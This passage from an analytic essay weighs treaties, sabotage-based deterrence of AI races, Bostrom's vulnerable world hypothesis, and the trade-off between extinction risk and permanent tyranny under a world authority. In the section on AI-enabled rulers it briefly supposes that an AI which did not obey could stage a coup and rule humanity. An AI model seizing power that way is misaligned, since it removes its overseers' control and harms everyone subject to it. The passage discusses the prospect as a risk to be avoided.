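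Finke notes that many governments, including the American one, still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their refusal has not removed any of its weapons. The exit clause was probably not the main problem, because inspectors had found evidence of undeclared plutonium before North Korea first tried to leave. A treaty without an exit clause would have made the later weapons programme clearly illegal, but would not have stopped it.

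The notice did give other governments time to respond in 1993, and they used it to negotiate. American officials also considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but a war could have devastated South Korea. In Powell's terms, *d* was too high for a preventive attack. No other state has left the treaty in over 50 years, so a right to withdraw does not necessarily lead many states to use it. Most members have little use for nuclear weapons, or have a protector that would object to their building them.

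### Ukraine gives up its weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling and received compensation, including fuel for its power stations. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

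The memorandum did not require the three powers to defend Ukraine. They had to seek action from the UN Security Council only if somebody attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there. American negotiators had deliberately offered "assurances" instead of the "guarantees" that the United States gives its allies.

Ukraine gave up its warheads within two years, but needed Russia to keep its promise indefinitely. This is a severe form of the commitment problem, because the exchange weakened the side that depended on the promise. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. Stalin invaded anyway, so refusing such a bargain can also fail.

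How much Ukraine gave up is disputed. Russia kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time, money and probably a break with the West to build a usable deterrent. The political scientist John Mearsheimer nevertheless argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons, because no Western country would defend it. The invasion has made promises like those in the memorandum much less valuable to the next state asked to disarm, though it doesn't prove that a Ukrainian deterrent would have worked. A state that gives up dangerous technology would be safer if the other side matched each irreversible step with one of its own.

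### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of non-compliance, but said it would keep to the limits. Neither government used the withdrawal clause, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

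Mamrov (2026), in the Russian state media report *Гатилов*, recounts that President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer required no new treaty. But according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), Washington wanted an improved agreement that included China.

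Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In July, according to Mamrov, the Russian ambassador Gennady Gatilov said the United States was ready to put reserve warheads back on its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. That is Russia's account, and Gatilov acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking of directly increasing its number of warheads. After the six months had passed, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that the Kremlin said in late September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

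On 19 November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limiting arsenals in their joint statement. The presidents also set no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

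China is the main difficulty because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, which gives it little reason to accept a limit now. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) put it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Trump said that China wanted the United States to cut 2,000 weapons first, which he called "a hard thing". But Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins talks, so China may be slightly more open to negotiating.

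The case supports Finke's concern about outsiders, because a two-party limit became less attractive to the United States as a third country's arsenal grew. It also shows the risk of a fixed term. The two governments did not produce a successor in fifteen years, and when the term ended, both could expand their arsenals without announcing or explaining a withdrawal.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

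States could also try to stop a violator before it wins. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect great powers to threaten any rival project that could give its owner control of the world. These states would start with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

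Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on disrupting the project before it succeeds, so it addresses the gunslingers' problem. If racing alone would give A a 40 per cent chance of permanent control, the agreement in the repeated game above would fail however patient the states were. If sabotage stopped three out of four attempts, that chance would fall to 10 per cent, and two fairly patient states could keep the agreement.

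*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Neither target was a great power that could easily respond in kind, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

#### Whether a state would know when to strike

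Several critics doubt that governments could tell when a rival was close to superintelligence. This is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes it as an important difference from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and talks would improve visibility.

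That is only a partial answer, because under a policy of sabotage, a mistaken estimate leads to an attack. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has broken the agreement, and an intelligence service would detect 80 per cent of violations but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is no violation. Only about 30 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that was keeping the agreement.

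Where to draw the line is also disputed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticises the proposal's red lines as unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing one at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors. David Abecassis objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that better monitoring would make earlier red lines possible. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while there may be no equally obvious sign that a line has been crossed if AI takes over research one task at a time.

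#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could still slow such a state, make it spend resources on protection and push it towards safer methods. Their reply gives up part of the original claim, because a state that keeps racing under attack has not been deterred.

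Rehman and colleagues also call the threat coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. In a crisis, each side could sincerely say this about the other's project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage needs neither, since it only has to stop the project. But a nuclear power might still retaliate against a country it wrongly blamed for an attack.

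Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if AI projects became immune to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. MAIM's proponents want states to avoid protecting their projects this heavily, but the same protection would keep out thieves and terrorists. They present MAIM as a way to gain some years to build a more verifiable arrangement. They also concede that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI programme of its own, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. Powell's model predicts the same decision for a state that expects a sudden and permanent loss of power.

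#### Making defeat survivable

Some analysts would rather reduce what a state loses by coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and also calls for greater resilience to deter conflict over AI. If a state could absorb a rival's breakthrough and still defend itself, one successful violation would no longer be decisive, and the threat to resume racing would again have some deterrent value. But resilience would not help against an AI that nobody controlled, and it could make a government less afraid of racing.

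## Whether survival requires a world authority

Exit clauses, threats to resume racing and even sabotage all leave a state free to break an agreement and take the consequences. That may be too much freedom if one violation could kill billions of people. Some writers conclude that humanity will survive only under an authority that can stop any state or person from using the most dangerous technologies. The fullest form of such an authority is world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes as all humankind united under one common political authority.

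### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck.

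His main example concerns the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would soon have discovered it anyway. Governments could hardly have confiscated all glass, metal and batteries. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

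Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets this threshold well below extinction because he thinks even a disaster of this size could justify drastic precautions.

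The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States can't watch their people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

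He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Vulnerability | Example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy (Type 1) | Nuclear bombs made from glass and metal | A few people with very unusual motives | Preventive policing in every state |
| Powerful actors gain by destruction (Type 2a) | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply | A few states with ordinary motives | Global governance |
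| Many actors gain from small harms (Type 2b) | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Millions of people and companies | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| A technology hides a fatal risk (Type 0) | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Responsible people who misjudge the risk | More caution, if nobody else then rushes ahead |

If destruction became easy, punishment would not be enough to prevent it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, cannot be deterred. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because it helps only if the remaining half would be too few to devastate civilisation, and nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone. The police would therefore have to intercept nearly every attacker. Bostrom imagines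 a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent dangers that come from their governments. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have struck first for fear that the other would. A global authority could have ordered both sides to dismantle their weapons. It could have sent inspectors to check, or kept its own arsenal in case anyone cheated. Bostrom places a race to superintelligence in the same category, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system to keep a more reckless rival from winning.

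Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to monitor its people, including states whose constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom thinks that if one state refused, the others would have grounds to treat it much as they treat a failed state that shelters terrorists.

### What Bostrom does and doesn't recommend

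Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the more reason people have to support stronger surveillance and global governance. He expressly does not judge whether this reason outweighs the objections, which include the danger of tyranny. Critics sometimes miss that he withholds judgement. In a forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the hypothesis, Tabarrok admitted he had been "a little sloppy" in describing Bostrom's proposal as a universal remedy.

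The authority Bostrom describes would need power over only the gravest problems between states. It would not have to be legitimate, since in theory a superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient. This makes the argument a much weaker case for world government in particular, since a democratic federation and a military empire would both meet the requirements.

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. Governments could screen workers in some biological laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA so that fewer people needed machines to make it. But he warns that such measures protect against only some dangers. Waiting for the others to appear before acting is risky because international negotiations can take decades, and governments might have only hours or days to respond if a blogger explained how to misuse a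 new discovery. One option is to build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

### Whether the world is so vulnerable

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that the damage small groups can do with guns, poison, germs or computers is growing over time. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by a standard index of lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

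This is good evidence against a steady trend, but Bostrom's argument does not need one, since a single discovery could change the situation. Hanson's other objection, that policies designed around extreme, unlikely disasters may be bad policies, is harder to answer. People can also imagine unlikely disasters caused by too much government, and nobody has a good way to weigh the two kinds of disaster against each other.

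In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Ordinary fires would go out, so its inhabitants might never have seen one. Once they knew enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the sand alight, and the fire would spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a civilisation's past safety is weak evidence that it will remain safe.

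The vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to test. Even if somebody invented a cheap doomsday weapon, this would not prove that the invention had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen adds that the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Vulnerability may therefore depend on the order in which people invent things. Tabarrok argues that broad and rapid progress can reduce the risk of drawing a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. This is plausible if progress brings protective inventions in time. Tabarrok also argues that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk.

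Another forum essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their small number matters a great deal if destroying civilisation would take hundreds of separate attackers, but very little if one pathogen would be enough. The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom answers that stopping it everywhere would be close to impossible and, if permanent, would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing the most dangerous technologies.

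Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but considers Bostrom's remedy extreme and best reserved for when the hypothesis is very probably true and the dangerous technology is imminent. He would rather researchers try to design surveillance that can detect preparations for a catastrophe and strongly guarantees everyone's existing liberties. He thinks there are many obvious improvements to try, because past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, but he offers no design.

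### The atomic bomb and Niebuhr's reply

The argument that technology makes a world authority necessary dates back to the first atomic bombs. In *The Struggle for the World*, the American political theorist James Burnham (1947) argued that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. He thought a voluntary world government was not yet possible, so he saw the realistic choice as one between a communist world order and one led by the United States.

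Many others hoped that nations would federate by consent. Before the bomb, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1942) described a debate between idealists, who wanted a single global government after the war, and realists, who doubted it was possible. In a later essay for *The Nation*, quoted in Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he objected that people don't create communities by signing a contract. He argued that every human community had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone deliberately changed its constitution, and that the world as a whole had no such history. He also noted that much of the American enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian.

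Niebuhr argues that the police can control a lawbreaking minority only if most people already accept the government as theirs. The unions described earlier mostly support this. The thirteen American states had fought a war together before they federated, whereas Syria soon left its hasty union with Egypt. *Factors of Cohesion*, an American's wartime essay in The Spectator, likewise said that a world community must grow and "cannot be manufactured".

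Niebuhr did not conclude that nations should give up on building a world community. According to Sabella's *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, he thought the attempt was all but inevitable. Niebuhr also strongly supported the United Nations, including the veto that the Baruch Plan would have restricted, according to Moore's *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence* (2020). The veto let the great powers cooperate where they agreed and kept the organisation from acting where they disagreed.

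The philosopher Susanne Langer thought that common institutions could come before common loyalty. Her *World Law and World Reform* argued that people attach their moral feelings to political institutions, so their consciences remain "tribal" as long as those institutions are national. If so, a world government could create some of the loyalty it needed. Fagley's *World Government vs. World Community* (1946) reported that Christian leaders wanted to pursue a common government and morality together. European integration gives each view some support. Common institutions came before any strong European loyalty and probably helped to create it, but the members still have their own armies, and Britain left.

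Niebuhr's objection is stronger against a federation by consent than against Burnham's empire, which would rely on force until a community had time to grow. But creating that empire might require the war that everyone wanted to avoid.

### Whether a world state is coming anyway

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, and guessed that it would take about 200 years. Jebari and Adler (2025) summarise his reasoning in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. He thinks nuclear weapons play a part, but that the main cause is the desire for recognition, or being accepted by others as an equal with a distinct identity. A group without recognition keeps struggling for it, and suppressing the struggle takes a lot of resources. The dominant group is not satisfied either, because it places little value on respect from people it considers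 inferior.

States that recognise each other fight more limited wars and start to cooperate against aggressors. But any of them can leave this arrangement, so no state's recognition is secure. Wendt concludes that only a world state could enforce recognition as a right, and that every other system will eventually break down.

The desire for recognition can also divide states. Groups that feel ignored often demand a state of their own, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Even if a world state eventually forms, it may come too late. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the next century were equally dangerous, the chance of catastrophe within Wendt's 200 years would be 31 per cent.

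Jebari and Adler make a broader claim. They define a world system of governance by its effects: much less war between states, a legitimate authority to settle disputes, and much easier cooperation. A world state would qualify, and so would a global union resembling the European one. They argue that three major theories of international relations all point towards some such system:

- Some realists, who think the lack of a higher authority makes states put their own security first, expect nuclear weapons to force states under a common power or a system of shared control.
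- Constructivists, who think ideas and identities shape what states want, can follow Wendt.
- Liberals, who emphasise trade, institutions and democracy, expect these to reinforce each other until war becomes practically impossible.

The value of surviving this century depends partly on whether a world system would later lower the risk for good. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would have an 84 per cent chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, so surviving this century would not gain it much time. If a world system did permanently lower the risk, surviving until then would be worth far more.

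The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would reduce the risk enough. The United States already has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a world state would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come mainly from ending wars and arms races, not from leaders who cared more. This is a good answer, but partly true by definition, because they count only systems that greatly reduce war.

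The theories also agree less than the paper suggests. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks states will not submit to institutions that serve the interests of the strongest, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer that modern weapons reach much further than those of the British Empire, but they leave his point about institutions for others to answer. They also note that trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022, though it had also grown rapidly before the First World War.

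### One government with the conflicts of many

People who disagree about religion, wealth or territory would still disagree under one government. Kenneth Waltz, another realist, warned in 1979 that the prospect of world government would encourage states to prepare for a world civil war. Wars within a single state can be as destructive as wars between states. The American Civil War killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China probably killed at least 20 million people.

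If A and B merged into a world government, their rival supporters would compete to control it, and the losers would have nowhere else to go. In the race models' terms, enmity could be very high. A state that expected to lose this contest might prefer to fight before the merger, for the reasons Powell gives.

Central control of the worst weapons would make many civil wars less dangerous, but only if the government kept that control. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup attempt against Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. World government would therefore replace the risk of nuclear war between states with the risk that one faction captures the whole arsenal. The second risk may well be smaller, but nobody has shown this.

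### Choosing the future without sharing values

Humanity could survive and still face what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Digital minds competing for work might similarly lose any trait that doesn't help them compete, including, in an extreme case, consciousness.

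Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Separate states could achieve the same through strong coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, it is at least as likely as all three failing. For example, suppose someone sees a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50 per cent chance of no defensive advantage if both are absent. They would have to accept at least a 15 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi gives no figures himself, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence in at least one of the three.

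Coordination is the most relevant of them for actors who do not share preferences. Assadi considers technologies that might reduce the two obstacles Fearon identified, private information and the inability to make binding promises. New cryptographic methods might let a state prove, for instance, that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader was bluffing. States could back a treaty with money in escrow, or jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce it.

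Treaty bots would work only if neither side could secretly tamper with them, which is difficult to ensure. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked trustworthy but could be fooled. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have got credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi doubts the common belief that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by reading each other's code, because one system may learn as little from a neural network's code as a person learns from a brain scan.

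He points out that people coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, with no outside enforcement. But a fisher who took the wrong spot was easy to see and could not ruin the whole town. Coordination is much harder when violations are hidden and the first may be fatal.

Assadi still suggests that promoting coordination may be better than promoting world government, which could become a global tyranny. A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could shape most of Earth's remaining time.

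### Bodies that govern one technology

States could instead give an international body real power over one dangerous activity and keep the rest of their autonomy. *Problem of World Government* describes a gradual route in which international bodies make rules that bind individuals directly, but only in limited fields. Such bodies might slowly gain authority that nobody had formally given them, until a world state seemed only a small step away. Advocates of world government rejected this route because they wanted a government first. Governments that fear a world state might also reject it, because it could lead to one.

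Narrow agreements have worked best where compliance required little sacrifice and outsiders had reason to join. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Industry developed substitutes, members restricted trade with non-members, and eventually every UN member joined. The IAEA has a harder task. It can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it has no force of its own to stop a government determined to build nuclear weapons.

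The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret programme that, according to Jebari and Adler, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. In 1979 the programme accidentally released anthrax spores. A world state with good inspectors might have discovered the programme, but so might a biological inspectorate with no other powers, if the Soviet Union had let it in.

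How narrow an international body's powers can be depends on the danger. Control over the supply of synthetic DNA could prevent many biological attacks without a common army or tax system. MIRI's draft treaty would regulate AI chips and research but leave most other policy to states. Neither would provide a general defence against a weapon that anyone could make from common materials.

A great power that refuses to comply is the hardest case. To force such a state to give up a weapon, an international body would need more power than the state has, and little except the body's own restraint would then keep it within its limits. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Jebari and Adler discuss, proposes dividing control instead. Several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons, so no single ruler could seize them all. This avoids a world state,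 but it works only if the great powers join the arrangement and stay in it.

A world government would have a clear advantage over specialised bodies if a new danger appeared suddenly, no body covered it, and some governments refused to act. Bostrom's argument shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. States can reduce the need for a world government by giving specialised bodies emergency powers in advance, such as the right to suspend a line of research for 90 days while governments negotiate. States would still have to trust those bodies not to declare emergencies too readily.

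## How protective power could become permanent tyranny

An authority strong enough to stop a great power from building a doomsday weapon could probably also stop anyone from removing its own leaders. If it became a permanent tyranny, humanity would survive but lose most of its prospects, which is also an existential catastrophe. A government deciding whether to join therefore has to compare one existential risk with another.

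### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the standard version of this worry in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A totalitarian government tries to remake human behaviour by imposing an official ideology through a single party, police terror, and control of the economy and the media. According to Caplan, such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but none of the major ones stayed totalitarian for long. He asks whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky.

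Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China ended or softened mostly by luck. Nazi Germany fell only because foreign armies defeated it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of their subjects starved. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened when new leaders took over. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev's reforms got out of control until the Soviet Union broke up. Living conditions were comparatively good when these reforms began, so Caplan doubts that economic failure forced them. He thinks the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

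Caplan attributes this change of heart mainly to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials were more likely than anyone else to see the outside world, and they could tell that people there were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from making such comparisons by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow ideas from abroad, and it eventually falls so far behind that its rivals could remove it at little risk to themselves.

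A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. It could stagnate safely because nobody would overtake it, and its future leaders would never see a better way to live. Caplan thinks totalitarianism could also last if a few states divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Each additional independent country would make it less stable, since any of them might liberalise and make the others look bad.

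Caplan admits that he has very few cases to work from. North Korea is an awkward one, because comparison with a much richer and freer South Korea hasn't brought the regime down, and the ruling family has passed power from father to son twice. But if a regime can manage succession next to such a rival, a world government without rivals might find it easier still.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries never falls, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He calls these figures guesswork, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on whether governments have rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5 per cent.

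In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, because one country could now use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this. He may be right, but whether the leader in an AI race would gain a decisive advantage is still disputed. If such an advantage is possible, a world without a common authority also runs some risk of permanent tyranny.

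### Nowhere else to go

*A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) adds two objections that apply even if a world government starts out democratic. Ilya Somin is a legal scholar who favours free trade and nearly open borders, so he isn't defending national sovereignty for its own sake.

Somin's first objection is that nobody could emigrate from a world state. He calls emigration "voting with your feet", and thinks people do it more carefully than they vote at the ballot box because a single vote almost never decides an election, while moving to another country certainly changes the government they live under. He accepts that a world government might open the borders between its regions, which would let people choose between local laws. They still couldn't escape the world government's own laws the way a state can leave a treaty that has an exit clause.

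The second objection is that voters know too little about policy. Because one vote matters so little, most people sensibly spend little time studying it. Somin expects voters' ignorance to get worse as a government grows. American voters who know little about their own government would also have to judge policies for China, and Chinese voters would have to judge policies for America. Demagogues have used such ignorance to take power in several democracies.

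A federal constitution could limit the central government, though Somin points out that central power has expanded over time in the United States, Canada and Australia, and that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. At that rate, the chance of dictatorship within a century is 63 per cent. Somin's essay and its later version for the Cato Institute both give it as 37 per cent, which is the chance that the government would still be democratic. The yearly rate is invented, and an old, rich democracy might do much better, but Somin notes that most of a world government's citizens would have little or no experience of living in a democracy.

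Somin thinks agreements among a few major powers could solve most global problems without any of these dangers. That works for greenhouse gases, because a deal between the largest emitters helps even if small countries ignore it, but not for a weapon that a single outsider could use to kill everyone.

### How AI could free a ruler from needing people

Every tyrant so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. During the coup attempt against Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

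Political scientists use selectorate theory to explain how this dependence shapes governments. To stay in power, a ruler must reward a "winning coalition" of supporters. If the coalition is large, the most efficient way to do this is through policies that benefit most people, whereas a ruler with a small coalition can pay off a few supporters and neglect everyone else. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a forum post, argues that AI will shrink the coalition a ruler needs, so political systems will increasingly favour small groups. A ruler whose machines could fight, police the streets, run the ministries and produce the country's wealth might need hardly anybody. Such a ruler might not have to stage a coup. Elections and courts could continue, but a general strike would achieve little if the economy didn't need the strikers' labour.

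AI might also solve the succession problem. In 2008 Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because the real threat comes from ruling-party insiders who hide their doubts. He worried more about brain scans, genetic screening for loyalty, and medicine that would keep a leader alive indefinitely. AI systems that read every official's messages might find the doubters without brain scans. A ruler could also train AI systems to enforce the same policies after the ruler's death. Operators can copy and back up software, so its aims needn't change between generations the way the Communist Party's did. This is the most worrying form of lock-in because it doesn't depend on persuading each new generation of leaders.

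Rulers who relied on AI would have weaknesses of their own. The forum post notes that AI needs centralised data centres, which an enemy could attack, although it predicts that this would make rulers hurry to consolidate their power. A ruler would also have to be sure that the AI would obey. If it didn't, it could stage a coup just as the generals it replaced could have, and the rest of humanity might be no better off under AI rule.

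Who builds the first such system could therefore matter a great deal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first project to develop artificial general intelligence will become a world government, and tentatively prefers a government-led project to a private one. Nobody designed company rules to restrain political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. A company's AI might answer to its chief executive, who could outwit the board or collude with it. A government-led project would at least start out subject to courts and a legislature, though its leaders could try to use the AI to escape their control.

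### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Let the survival of a free humanity be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *d* be the value that a permanent tyranny would destroy. If *d* is 0.9, life under the tyranny keeps a tenth of the value of a free future. If *d* is 2, the tyranny is worth −1, so it is as much worse than extinction as freedom is better. A protective authority is then worth having if

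extinction risk removed > *d* × tyranny risk added.

Suppose an authority would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent and raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent.

| | Free survival | Tyranny | Extinction | Expected value if *d* = 0.9 | Expected value if *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the authority** | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.882 | 0.86 |
| **With the authority** | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.905 | 0.85 |

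The authority removes 5 points of extinction risk but adds a risk of tyranny. If tyranny is 90 per cent as great a loss as extinction, the added risk is equivalent to 2.7 points of extinction risk, so the authority is worthwhile. If tyranny is twice as great a loss, the added risk is equivalent to 6 points, and the authority isn't worthwhile. The benefit and harm are equal when *d*, the loss from tyranny relative to extinction, is about 1.67.

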